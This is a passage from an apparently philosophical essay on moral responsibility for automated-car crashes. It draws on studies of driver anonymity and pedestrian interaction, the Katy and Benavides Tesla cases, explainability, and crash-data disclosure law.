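The address claim better explains why blaming the car makes no sense. The taxi cannot understand a demand for regard, or regret ignoring one. On McKenna's model, hitting the man was not a move in a moral conversation, because it expressed no attitude toward him. Taking the objective attitude toward a competent adult would be insulting, but it suits the car, because engineers do manage it, repair it and train its software.

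Gardner's basic responsibility is the ability to give the reasons one actually acted on, without inventing better ones afterwards. People often fail at this, but they can at least recognise a reason as good or bad. The car would have to be able to do the same, and its explanation of the crash, however fluent, would have to match what actually determined its behaviour. The address claim does not rule out such a machine, but the car would need more than the ability to drive well.

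The duty to report is easier to apply to the taxi. The taxi can stop and alert the emergency services, though it cannot apologise. If the duty exists only to ensure that each crash is reported, an automatic message works as well as a phone call.

The family has as much standing to ask what happened as they would if a person had been driving, but nobody in the car can answer them. They can turn to the company that built or operates it, but Gardner remarks in passing that his account of why rational beings want to explain themselves arguably does not apply to corporations. The family may therefore have to rely on someone with the power to make the company answer.

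## How cars and driverless vehicles change dealings between road users

Coeckelbergh claims that cars hide drivers from one another and that a driverless car leaves nobody to feel responsible to. Researchers have tested parts of these claims. Drivers seem to behave somewhat worse when other people cannot see them. But pedestrians deciding whether to cross mostly watch how a vehicle moves and seldom exchange signals with the driver. The absence of a driver therefore disrupts crossings less than one might expect.

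### Drivers behind glass

A driver enclosed in a car might behave badly because nobody can see her, or because she cannot see the person she is dealing with. Coeckelbergh's argument depends on the second explanation, but two of the main experiments on anonymity tested the first.

In *Anonymity and aggressive driving behavior*, a field study, a driver working with the researchers pulled in front of each of 60 motorists in convertibles or 4x4s at a stoplight and stayed still for 12 seconds after the light turned green. Half the motorists had the top down and half had it up. Those with the top up honked sooner, longer and more often. The motorists had presumably chosen whether to have the top up or down, though, and someone enjoying the sun may be in less of a hurry.

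Random assignment avoids this problem. In a simulator experiment, *Effects of trait driving anger, anonymity, and aggressive stimuli*, participants drove more aggressively when they were anonymous. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect. If aggression follows a bell curve, the average anonymous driver was more aggressive than about 61% of the identifiable ones, compared with 50% if anonymity made no difference.

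These results do not establish that enclosed drivers see others less as people. A driver whom others can recognise might hold back for fear of embarrassment or a fight, whatever she thinks of the person in front.

*Naturalistic Studies of Aggressive Behavior* comes closer to Coeckelbergh's claim. In an experiment with 92 male drivers, the researchers varied the visibility of the person blocking the road, which significantly affected how often the drivers honked. They interpreted low visibility as a form of dehumanisation, but a driver who cannot see the other person also cannot see why that person has stopped. In *Situational Factors Contributing to the Expression of Aggression on the Roads*, O'Brien, Tay and Watson also varied an offending driver's anonymity, as well as the driver's age and gender. They used imagined scenarios, which are weaker evidence than real honking because people may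 not know how they would react.

Honking is also very different from running someone over, and none of these experiments measured whether drivers take less care to avoid hitting people they cannot see.

SSTI's *Notice any suspicious people while you were driving today?* (2014) describes a study in which drivers judged a group of young people in a park to be more threatening than did cyclists, walkers and public transport users. The researchers' explanation is that people who pass quickly get only a "thin slice" of information and form more extreme impressions from it. This gives limited support to Coeckelbergh's suspicion that driving distorts how people perceive others, though he describes a different distortion, since someone who finds teenagers threatening still sees them as people.

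### Why cyclists are a useful test

Cyclists are not enclosed in a vehicle. If enclosure were the main obstacle to seeing other road users as people, drivers should see cyclists as people fairly easily.

Many people apparently do not see cyclists as fully human. Delbosc, Naznin and colleagues (2019) surveyed 442 Australians for *Dehumanization of cyclists predicts self-reported aggressive behaviour toward them*, which they call a pilot study. Respondents placed cyclists on a picture scale, either from ape to human or from cockroach to human. According to Monash University's *Face off*, 55% of non-cyclists and 30% of cyclists rated cyclists as not completely human. Streetsblog USA's *Study Aggressive Driving Is Linked to Seeing Cyclists as Less Than Human* (2019) gives 49% for non-cyclists, and an average rating of 82 out of 100.

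Respondents who rated cyclists at 89 or below reported 1.87 times as much direct aggression towards cyclists as those who rated them above 90. Such aggression was fairly common. Of all respondents, 17% said they had deliberately blocked a cyclist with their car, and 11% said they had deliberately driven close to one.

The link between the ratings and the aggression is plausible, but its direction is unclear. Someone who has just had a row with a cyclist might pick the cockroach as an insult, without believing that cyclists are less than human. Many cyclists themselves rated cyclists below 100, which also suggests that some respondents did not take the scale literally. The sample was not random and included too many high-income men.

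Delbosc and colleagues suggest that cyclists seem less human partly because they move mechanically and motorists seldom see their faces, according to MinnPost's *Do drivers consider cyclists to be fully human* (2019). In a later Australian study of what riders wear, 563 participants looked at pairs of photographs of people holding a bicycle and chose the one who looked "less human". They were 2.5 times more likely to choose riders with helmets than bareheaded ones, and 3.7 times more likely to choose riders in safety vests, The Conversation's *Safety vests and helmets make cyclists look less human* reports. A vest does not cover the face, so hidden faces cannot be the whole explanation. Participants also had to choose someone even if they thought the question absurd. Limb, one of the researchers, says in Cosmos's *Do people really think cyclists are sub-human* that this research is "still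 in its infancy".

Evidence about how drivers behave is harder to interpret. In 2007 the psychologist Ian Walker reported that drivers passed him slightly closer when he cycled in a helmet, and left more room when he wore a long wig that made him look like a woman from behind. He suggested that drivers assume helmeted riders are experienced and predictable. Olivier and Walter reanalysed his data in 2013 and disputed that helmets mattered. Even if Walker was right, the closer passes may reflect a judgement about his skill, and need not mean that drivers saw him as less human.

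The research on cyclists partly supports Coeckelbergh. Some drivers regard cyclists with contempt, and those drivers admit to more aggression. But cyclists are in plain view, so the car body is at most one of several causes of this contempt.

### How people settle who goes first

When a pedestrian crosses a road without traffic lights, the pedestrian and an approaching driver must work out who will wait. On one view, they do this through social interaction. *Interpersonal communication and issues for autonomous vehicles* describes how they may use eye contact to acknowledge that the driver is yielding. IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People* argues that pedestrians in the Boston area take a lack of interaction as a sign that the driver has not seen them, and that people in parts of New York avoid eye contact to force the other party to yield.

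Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, measured how often such exchanges happen. At six places in Leeds, Munich and Athens, pairs of observers recorded 701 encounters between a pedestrian and an approaching vehicle. One watched the pedestrian and the other the driver. No driver honked, and only two flashed their lights. About 4% of drivers and about 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture, but 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle.

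Drivers communicated mostly by slowing down. At a zebra crossing in Munich, where pedestrians had priority, 73% of vehicles slowed for the pedestrian and 55% stopped. When people crossed a Munich street away from a zebra crossing, none of the 25 vehicles slowed for them. Of the 144 pedestrians questioned, about half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver.

Eye contact may be more common than these counts suggest. Lee and colleagues planned to record it but dropped it after a pilot because observers could not be sure when it occurred. Of the pedestrians they questioned, 27% said they had used eye contact to signal that they wanted to cross. Nicolas Guéguen and colleagues found in a 2015 field experiment that French drivers stopped more often for pedestrians who stared at them. The six sites were also mostly on roads with a 50 km/h limit. Lee and colleagues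 expect more gestures where traffic is slower, or where two people have each stopped for the other and one has to go first.

Still, the observations weaken the practical form of Coeckelbergh's worry that people who meet a machine will not know what it is about to do. People already predict what a vehicle will do from its speed, distance and braking, and a machine can brake as clearly as a human driver can.

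His moral worry remains. When a driver slows down for a pedestrian, she assumes somebody has noticed her and is letting her cross. If the driver then accelerates, she can reasonably resent it. When a driverless car slows down, she may be able to predict what will happen next just as well, but nobody in the car has given way to her. Counting gestures cannot settle whether that matters.

In the invented motorway crash, the driver and the man could not have made eye contact at 150 metres. She also did not need to recognise him as a person to protect him, because a stalled car in the lane is reason enough to brake, whether or not anyone is standing behind it. Much of road users' safety comes from habits like braking for an obstacle, which work even when a driver is not thinking of anyone in particular. Failing to see others as people is therefore less dangerous than it would be if drivers braked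 only out of regard for someone they had noticed.

### Meeting a car that drives itself

If people communicate mainly through movement, an automated car's movements also communicate, whether or not its designers meant them to. In *The Trouble with Autopilots* (2017), Barry Brown and Eric Laurier used publicly available videos of Tesla's Autopilot and Google's self-driving car to study how the people in these cars and the drivers around them interpreted what the cars did. Other drivers treat a gap or a change of speed as a message, and they may misunderstand one that the system produced for technical reasons.

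Brown returned to the subject with Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen in *The Halting Problem* (2023), which uses videos of Waymo's cars and of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system. The cars sometimes failed to yield, and sometimes failed to go when others yielded to them. In one scene, a family is waiting at the kerb and the car slows down. The parents wave it on, but it stops. When they start to cross, the car moves off again and they have to step back. A person in the car apologises to them for the car.

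A human driver could make the same mistake but would probably see the wave and understand it. The family had trouble because the car's movements made no sense as a sequence, though each was easy to read. People chose to upload these videos, and awkward scenes attract more viewers than smooth ones, so the videos are good evidence that such failures occur but not of how often.

Experiments with hidden drivers suggest that ordinary encounters go better. In *Ghost Driver*, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016) disguised a driver as a car seat so that the car appeared empty, and studied 67 people who met it at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians who saw no driver mostly managed without trouble, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out. This fits what Lee and colleagues found, since people coped with the driver's absence but the unexpected movement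 disturbed them. It is harder to say what the driver's absence changed by itself because, as *Autonomy bias* points out, few studies have separated the effect of automation from the way a vehicle looks or drives.

People may also learn to take advantage of cautious driverless cars. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball models a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side would rather go first but both lose badly if neither waits. Pedestrians usually give way to human drivers because a driver might be distracted or aggressive. If they know that a car will always stop, they can walk out whenever they like. On this model, pedestrians would treat the car worse because they understand it well, which is nearly the reverse of what Coeckelbergh fears.

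### Fire crews, crowds and passengers

Driverless taxis now encounter people who need them to do more than brake. In January 2023, San Francisco firefighters broke the window of a driverless Cruise taxi to stop it moving through the scene of a fire. A human driver would have stopped when someone shouted. Emergency crews need to be able to give unusual instructions to whoever is in charge of a vehicle, which is a case of what philosophers call address. The pedestrians Lee and colleagues studied rarely needed to address a driver in this way, so the results offer little reassurance about fires and road closures.

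Some people have attacked driverless cars. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters disabled driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and a crowd burned a Waymo there in February 2024. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set fire to several more. The absence of anyone inside may partly explain the aggression, since attackers risk neither hurting a driver nor having one fight back. But crowds have burned ordinary parked cars too, and a Waymo is a conspicuous piece of a large company's property, covered in cameras. The attacks are better evidence of attitudes to the company than of how people perceive other road users.

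Obstructing a driverless car is morally different when it has passengers, because it also affects people who cannot simply drive away. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number, and the car stayed where it was. They plainly saw her as a person, and used the car's cautious driving to trap her.

### Whether people treat the car as someone

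Coeckelbergh hoped that people might take more care around a car they saw as a quasi-other. People readily see cars this way. Theobald, Joisten and colleagues (2023) note in *Investigating the Influence of Perceived Anthropomorphism of Vehicles on Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions* that people tend to see the front of a vehicle as a face and attribute a personality to the vehicle.

People are sometimes polite to cars that appear to have no driver. The Engineer's *Pedestrian study gauges reactions to visual prompts on ghost driven autonomous car* reports on a University of Nottingham experiment in which the driver was hidden. Pedestrians still gestured to the car, for example to thank it, although most of those surveyed believed it was driverless. One of the researchers took this as a sign that people still expect something social from such encounters, but it could equally be habit. Thanking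 a car takes little effort, and the experiment did not test whether the same pedestrians would have inconvenienced themselves for it.

There is better evidence that people trust a car more when it seems human. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley (2014) put people in a driving simulator with an ordinary car, an automated one, or an automated one with a name, a gender and a voice. The two automated cars drove identically, but people trusted the humanlike one more. They also blamed it less than the plain automated car for a crash that another vehicle had caused.

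The name and voice did not make the car safer, so any trust they added was unjustified. That trust could be harmful at Level 2, where a supervisor already has trouble staying wary. However, the experiment involved people inside the car, while Coeckelbergh's hope was about other drivers. On the present evidence, people who see a car as someone are more likely to rely on it than to look after it.

### Displays that signal what a car will do

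Engineers have proposed giving automated cars external displays, such as lights, text or projected symbols, to replace the signals a driver might give. Some displays show only that the automation is on, while others show pedestrians that the car is stopping or about to start. Researchers usually test them in virtual reality or in cars with hidden drivers, to see whether pedestrians understand the message, feel safer, or cross sooner.

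Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which displays signalling what a car would do helped people make safe decisions, and others in which pedestrians ignored the displays and watched the car's speed. In an earlier experiment by Lee's group, participants rated the same pulsing light and rapid sound as the best signal both for "I am giving way" and for "I will start moving". A pedestrian who mistook the second meaning for the first could walk in front of a car as it started moving.

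The Nottingham researchers compared a strip of lights with a display of eyes. Pedestrians looked at the eyes more, preferred them, and rated them higher for trust and clarity. But eyes suggest to a pedestrian that the car has seen her, which is true only if the designers have linked the display to the sensors and the sensors have detected her. If the system has missed her, the eyes could make her less cautious when she most needs to be careful.

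Displays also face a moral objection. When a driver waves someone across, she gives an assurance, and if she then drives at them she has to explain herself. A display only gives information, and there is nobody in the car to answer for it if it is false. Making the display clearer would not meet this objection.

The objection is right about the car, but displays can still be useful, and someone can still be accountable for them. Pedestrians have relied on traffic lights for a century without thinking that the lights owe them anything. If the lights show green in both directions at once, the public body that runs them has to explain why. A company that puts a "safe to cross" message on its cars could answer for it in the same way. It would have made the assurance in advance to everyone who might meet one of its cars, without noticing any particular person.

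### What remote staff can see and do

Some driverless cars can get help from people elsewhere. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this arrangement to phoning a friend. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, such as a lane partly closed off by cones, it can send a question to a remote worker. The worker sees the car's camera views and can answer the question or suggest a route. According to Waymo, the automated system remains in control throughout and may disregard the advice. Emergency crews can also phone the company.

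A remote worker may well recognise a pedestrian on her screen as a person, which would restore part of the relation that Coeckelbergh thinks is missing. But the relation is one-way, because the pedestrian cannot see her, does not know whether anyone is watching, and cannot catch her eye. She also usually becomes involved only when the car alerts her that it needs help, so she is not continuously watching the road as a driver should.

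How well the arrangement works also depends on how many cars need help at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. The company said that its cars can treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a person a request to confirm, and that there were so many requests at once that some answers came late.

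Delays like these mostly waste other people's time, because a car waiting for advice is usually stationary. At motorway speed there would be no time to wait for an answer. A remote worker can get a stranded taxi moving again, but she could hardly have saved the man behind the stalled car, even if the system had detected something and sent her a query about it.

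## Finding out what happened after a crash

Anyone who ascribes responsibility also has to know what happened. Before the man's family can blame the driver for looking at a screen, someone has to establish that she did look, for how long, whether the automation was on, and whether the car had detected the stalled vehicle. Recorded evidence reveals much more about the car than about the driver's mind. The carmaker, which may itself be at fault, also holds much of this evidence.

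### The steps of a reconstruction

Investigators need to establish who or what was driving, and early impressions can be wrong. In April 2021 a Tesla left the road in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and burned, killing both people in it. Local police said they believed nobody had been in the driver's seat, according to Claims Journal's *Automated Steering ‘Not Available’ on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021). Home security footage showed the owner getting into that seat. The NTSB (2021) later examined the steering wheel and the car's event data recorder, and found that both the driver's and passenger's seats were occupied at the time of the crash.

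When a car crashes, its *event data recorder* saves readings such as speed, braking and accelerator position, typically from the last five seconds before impact. In the invented crash, the stalled car comes into view 5.4 seconds before the collision, so the recorder would capture nearly the whole approach, at a steady 100 km/h with no braking. The data for the other driver, whose mind wandered, would be practically the same.

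The automation's logs can also record whether the system was on, what warnings it gave and what it detected. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the logs showed that the system had detected her several seconds before impact. In the invented case, the logs would contain no trace of the stalled car. That could mean the sensors missed it, the software discarded it, or the automated car never saved the relevant data.

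Video from outside the car can show when the obstacle became visible, and a cabin camera can show where the driver was looking. Phone and touchscreen records can show when someone used a device. Investigators then have to match the clocks on these sources. In the invented crash, looking away for one more second makes the collision far more severe, so a one-second error in matching the clocks could greatly change their account of what happened.

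They also have to ask the driver, who is the only source for much of what she thought.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open about the driver's awareness | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed and pedal use just before impact | Why she pressed a pedal, or didn't | Whoever has the car, often the police |
| Automation logs | Whether the system was on, what it detected, what warnings it gave | Whether she noticed the warnings or knew what the system was doing | The carmaker, and sometimes a computer in the car |
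| Outside video | The car's path and what was in view | Whether she saw what was in view | The car's owner, the carmaker, neighbours or other drivers |
| Cabin video | Where her eyes and hands were | Whether she took in what she was looking at | The carmaker or the car's owner, if the car saved it |
| Phone and touchscreen records | When someone used a device | How long she looked at it, and what she noticed meanwhile | The driver, phone and app companies, the carmaker |
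| Testimony | What she says she saw, believed and intended | Whether her memory is accurate and her account honest | The driver and any witnesses |

For the driver who looked at her screen, a four-second touchscreen entry and cabin video would together leave little doubt about what she did. The driver whose mind wandered leaves almost no trace, because the recordings would also fit a mistaken belief that the car would brake or an unusually slow reaction.

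### A crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the car had been in Full Self-Driving mode, according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system, which a driver has to supervise. In an arrest affidavit, he is reported to have said that he was making a food delivery, changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out". Tesla disputed his account, and one of its vice-presidents said the driver had overridden the system by flooring the accelerator.

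Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, but no court has ruled on the charge yet. The dead woman's family sued him and Tesla. According to Fox 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* (2026), they allege that the car either failed to recognise the end of the street or accelerated by itself, and that Tesla's marketing overstated what the system could do.

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), supports part of each account. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving, as he said. But data recovered from the car indicated that he then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator, and that the car was going faster than 70 mph (113 km/h) when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit. The Associated Press (2026) took this to suggest that the software was not to blame, but the NTSB has not yet named a cause.

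These data don't show why the pedal was down. He may have pressed it deliberately, or meant to brake and pressed the wrong pedal. He may have lost consciousness with his foot on it. Or, as the family suggests in its lawsuit, the car may have accelerated without him, in which case the recorded pedal position would have to be wrong. We have some reason to doubt this last explanation. When NASA engineers examined Toyotas for the American road safety regulator in 2011, after many similar complaints, they found no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous accelerations. But they studied other cars, so their findings can't establish what happened in this one.

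According to the affidavit, nobody used the brake in the minute before the crash. This is equally consistent with deliberate acceleration, pressing the wrong pedal and losing consciousness. The affidavit also records that the driver denied having felt ill and had no alcohol or common street drugs in his system. His denial weakens the case for a medical explanation, but if he did pass out, it also makes it harder to blame him for an earlier choice. A driver is at fault for continuing to drive after feeling faint, but may have a complete excuse if he collapses without warning.

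Even the driver's own testimony may not settle whether he passed out. People who faint often don't remember it, so someone may infer from a gap in his memory that he lost consciousness. But a blow to the head could leave a similar gap. Medical examinations, cabin footage and a detailed record of how the pedal moved would be better evidence.

Four days after the crash, and three weeks before the NTSB's report, Tesla published its account of how the accelerator was used, according to Covering Katy News' *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash*. The NTSB's data matched Tesla's account. In July, court records listed the driver's next hearing for 10 August. The NTSB's final report will take longer, 12 to 24 months according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*.

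### Benavides v. Tesla

The Katy data became available within weeks. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs spent years trying to get theirs.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, a man was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the driver had accelerated to 62 mph (100 km/h) in a 45 mph zone, and that Tesla's instructions warned against using Autopilot on such a road.

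The missing evidence was a "collision snapshot", a file showing what the car's cameras had detected. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui use court records to reconstruct what happened to the file. The car uploaded it to Tesla's servers right after the crash and then automatically marked its own copy for deletion. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the server copy later. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted.

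In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the police and hired a hacker who specialised in damaged Teslas. Tesla had proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what was on it, but the hacker objected that this could destroy evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead and within minutes found the key data, along with proof that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then said in court that it had possessed the data all along. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla's failure to produce the data was intentional, but she ordered the company to pay the cost of the recovery.

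Both sides then claimed that the data supported them. A video the hacker made from the recovered data shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) away and a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 metres) away. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer pointed out that the car never warned the driver that the road was ending.

Both could be partly right. At 62 mph the car would cover 52 metres in about 1.9 seconds. With the same assumptions as in the invented crash (1.5 seconds to react and braking at 7 m/s²), a driver who first reacted to a warning at that distance would still hit the parked vehicle at about 90 km/h. Had the car itself braked fully at that moment, it would have hit the vehicle at about 24 km/h. So a warning on detecting the vehicle would have come too late to help much, whereas immediate braking might have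 saved a life. But an attentive driver could have looked for the stop sign and the end of the road without waiting for the car to detect anything, so the car's detection distances don't establish what a person could have seen.

The logs contained better evidence about the driver. When he ignored Autopilot's warnings to pay attention, the car gave him a "strikeout", which disabled the system until he put the car in park and back into drive. According to Marquette Law School, he collected 23 of these in three months, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. The strikeouts make it hard for him to claim that he didn't know he was supervising badly. They also support the plaintiffs' case that Tesla's safeguards were too weak, since he could get the system back so easily.

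In August 2025 the jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company (Reuters, 2025). The driver was not a defendant, having settled separately. The percentages divide responsibility for the purpose of compensation, and there is no reason to think they measure how much moral blame each deserves.

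Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Stempel, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). The judge refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case is now before a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, where Tesla maintains that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). In September 2026 the plaintiffs answered that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot's branding and defects misled the driver and led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). No ruling had been reported by early October.

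### Many hands and many things

Even complete data might not reveal who was at fault. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which many officials contribute to a decision and it is hard to identify anyone responsible for the result. The same problem arises when many people develop an automated car. One engineer may have chosen the sensors in the invented driver's car, another set the level of confidence at which the software reacts to an object, and a manager approved the release. Each may have known only part of what the others were doing.

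In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019), Coeckelbergh adds a problem of *many things*, since an outcome also depends on many pieces of technology that affect one another. The camera may have worked as its supplier promised, and the software may have classified the images as well as anyone could expect, yet together they missed a stationary car. Coeckelbergh also stresses time. People design, train, update and maintain a system over years, so an investigator has to ask who did what and when, as well as which part failed.

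The two problems call for different investigations. Engineers can test a camera and its software separately and then together. To find out who knew about a weakness, investigators need emails, test reports and witnesses. The snapshot in *Benavides* involved both problems. Some of the steps that made it disappear were automatic, and a person probably took another. The judge found that Tesla had failed to produce the snapshot but could not find that anyone had meant to hide it.

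Sometimes investigators simply lack information, and better records would identify someone who was careless. But there may be no such person, because ten people can each make reasonable decisions that together produce a dangerous car. More evidence would then show that no individual was to blame, but it would not settle whether the company was.

### Who is owed an explanation

The usual argument for making automated systems explainable is that the people who use or build them can't be responsible for what they are doing unless they understand how the systems work. Coeckelbergh accepts this argument in his 2019 paper, but thinks it leaves out the people whom the systems' decisions affect. If responsibility includes answerability, those people may ask for reasons, and someone has to be able to give them. He regards this as an additional justification for explainability, and perhaps the primary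 one.

On Coeckelbergh's view, explanations do not serve only the agent, so a carmaker would still owe the man's family an account of the crash after its engineers had understood it and fixed the software. It would owe them one even if nothing could be fixed, for instance because the company no longer made that car.

A technical explanation might give the family nothing they could recognise as a reason. Suppose engineers find that the software gave the stalled car a confidence score of 0.31, and that it brakes only for objects that score at least 0.5. They might add an image highlighting the pixels that lowered the score. This could explain well why the car did not brake, but the dead man's sister wants to know why anyone let a car on the road that would drive into her brother, and it doesn't tell her that. In Gardner's terms, the score is a cause of what the car did, but nobody's reason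 for doing it. A simplified explanation of a complicated model may also misdescribe how the model reached its output.

Coeckelbergh can reply that people, not the machine, have to answer for the crash, and that technical explanations give them something to base their answers on. Someone chose the threshold of 0.5, perhaps because the engineers had found that a lower one made cars brake hard for shadows and bridges, so that other drivers hit them from behind. The family can dispute that reason. They can also ask how many stationary cars the company expected the system to miss, whether it told its customers, and why it allowed the system on motorways at all.

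The objection shows that a company doesn't fulfil its duty to explain just by publishing a model's internal workings, but it doesn't defeat the duty itself. The reply to the objection works only where the technical findings lead back to a human choice. If the model missed the car because of a pattern in its training data that nobody chose or could have noticed, the company can truthfully explain only why it released a system with unpredictable faults, though that may be what it should be asked to explain anyway.

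### Measuring who left whom a way out

Ashwin George, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) have tried to make part of this inquiry precise by proposing a measure of causal responsibility in traffic called *feasible action-space reduction*. In their account, one road user affects another by taking away her safe options. An action is feasible for someone if it does not lead to a collision, given what everybody else does.

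To calculate the measure, count the feasible actions the affected person would have had if the other party had done what the norms of the situation prescribe. Call this number N. Then count those she has given what the other party actually did, and call this M. The reduction is

(N − M) ÷ N

The published version also keeps the result between −1 and 1 and avoids division by zero. A result of 1 means the other party removed every safe option, 0 means he made no difference, and a negative number means he created options.

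In a simplified version of the invented crash, suppose the man behind the stalled car can stay where he is, step back, step left or step right. If the approaching car brakes as it should, all four options are safe, so N is 4. If it drives on and only the sideways steps would get him clear, M is 2 and the reduction is (4 − 2) ÷ 4, or 0.5. If it arrives too fast for him to get clear, M is 0 and the reduction is 1.

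The result depends heavily on the chosen norm. If the prescribed action were to keep going at 100 km/h, N and M would be equal, and the car would score 0 for running him over. Nobody would choose that norm here, but in a dispute over who should have given way, choosing the norm could already settle the answer.

This calculation of causal responsibility uses only movements, so it is not enough to establish blame. The car would score the same if its driver was looking at a screen, daydreaming or having a stroke, or if it had no driver. The score also does not divide responsibility between a driver and the software that steers for her, since both act through the same vehicle. To blame her, we would also have to know what she could have done and what she knew or should have known. The measure may be more useful in a pile-up, where it could help investigators decide which of a dozen vehicles to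 look at more closely.

### Duties to record and disclose

What anyone can find out depends partly on what the law makes companies record and hand over.

UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021 in countries that apply it, covers Level 3 automated lane-keeping systems. Cars with these systems must record when the system was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, when the driver overrode it and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. These records help settle whether the driver or the system was in charge, but they give times only to about the nearest second and don't include what the cameras saw. The invented car is at Level 2, so this regulation would not apply to it. UN Regulation No. 160 sets standards for event data recorders, which the European Union has required in all new cars since July 2024. EU law bars these recorders from storing anything that identifies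 the owner, and lets authorities obtain the data for accident research and analysis.

The United States does not require carmakers to fit event data recorders, but nearly all do, and federal rules set what the recorders must record. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that will lengthen the pre-crash record from 5 seconds to 20. Under a 2015 federal law, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and other people generally need consent or a court order to get them. The law covers the recorder in the car and does not give the owner the much more detailed files that a carmaker may keep on its servers.

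Since 2021 NHTSA has also ordered companies to report serious crashes of cars with Level 2 or higher automation. The order covers any such crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't leave a crash out because the driver pressed a pedal at the last moment, as the driver in Katy apparently did. But companies can report only the crashes they learn of, and a carmaker whose cars transmit data will learn of more. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep some details confidential, including the description of what happened. The reports are useful for spotting patterns but help much less when a family wants to understand one death.

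The EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. It does not specify what a car must record, but an injured person who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which comes close to the kind of explanation Coeckelbergh has in mind.

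If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. This is a much stronger incentive to disclose than having to repay the cost of recovering a file, as Tesla did in *Benavides*. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove one, provided she shows that a defect is likely. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has at its disposal. A carmaker that had deleted a snapshot, or sincerely believed it had, might argue that it had nothing to disclose, and the courts would have to decide whether it should have kept the file.

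## Deciding which person or company has to answer

Once investigators know what happened in a crash, someone has to decide who must answer for it. In the invented case, the obvious person is the driver who looked at her screen, though others may have to answer too. The decision is harder if her mind wandered through no fault of her own, and harder still if the car was an empty taxi. It might then be that nobody meets all the conditions for responsibility, which would leave a responsibility gap.

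### Six candidates

| Candidate | Control | Knowledge | What they can answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver supervising at Level 2 | Could brake or steer at any moment | Could have seen the man, but may have misjudged the car | Where she was looking, and why |
| Passenger in a driverless taxi | Chose the destination | Knew neither the scene nor the failure rate | Taking the ride |
| Remote worker | Can help once the car contacts her | Knows what the cameras show her | Her advice |
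| Engineers | Settled in advance how the car responds | May know the weaknesses of their own part | Their design choices |
| Company | Could delay, update or withdraw the system | May know how often it fails, but not where it will fail next | Putting it on the road |
| Regulator | Could restrict or ban it | Knows mainly what companies report | Allowing it |

The passenger is the weakest candidate for responsibility. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines an automated car factory that runs only when a person presses a button. He thinks that person is responsible for the car if the robots build it as planned. But if they find a part missing and redesign the car to work without it, he thinks it may be too much to hold her responsible for the whole result. A passenger in an automated taxi starts the journey in much the same way but has even less to do with how the machine works.

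The company knows something different from what the driver could have known. Suppose it estimates from its tests that the system misses one stalled car in 2,000, and its customers' cars approach 100,000 stalled cars a year with the system on. The company should then expect about 50 misses a year and, if drivers fail to step in on 2% of those occasions, about one crash a year. It can foresee that somebody will probably be hit, even though it cannot know that this man will be standing on this motorway.

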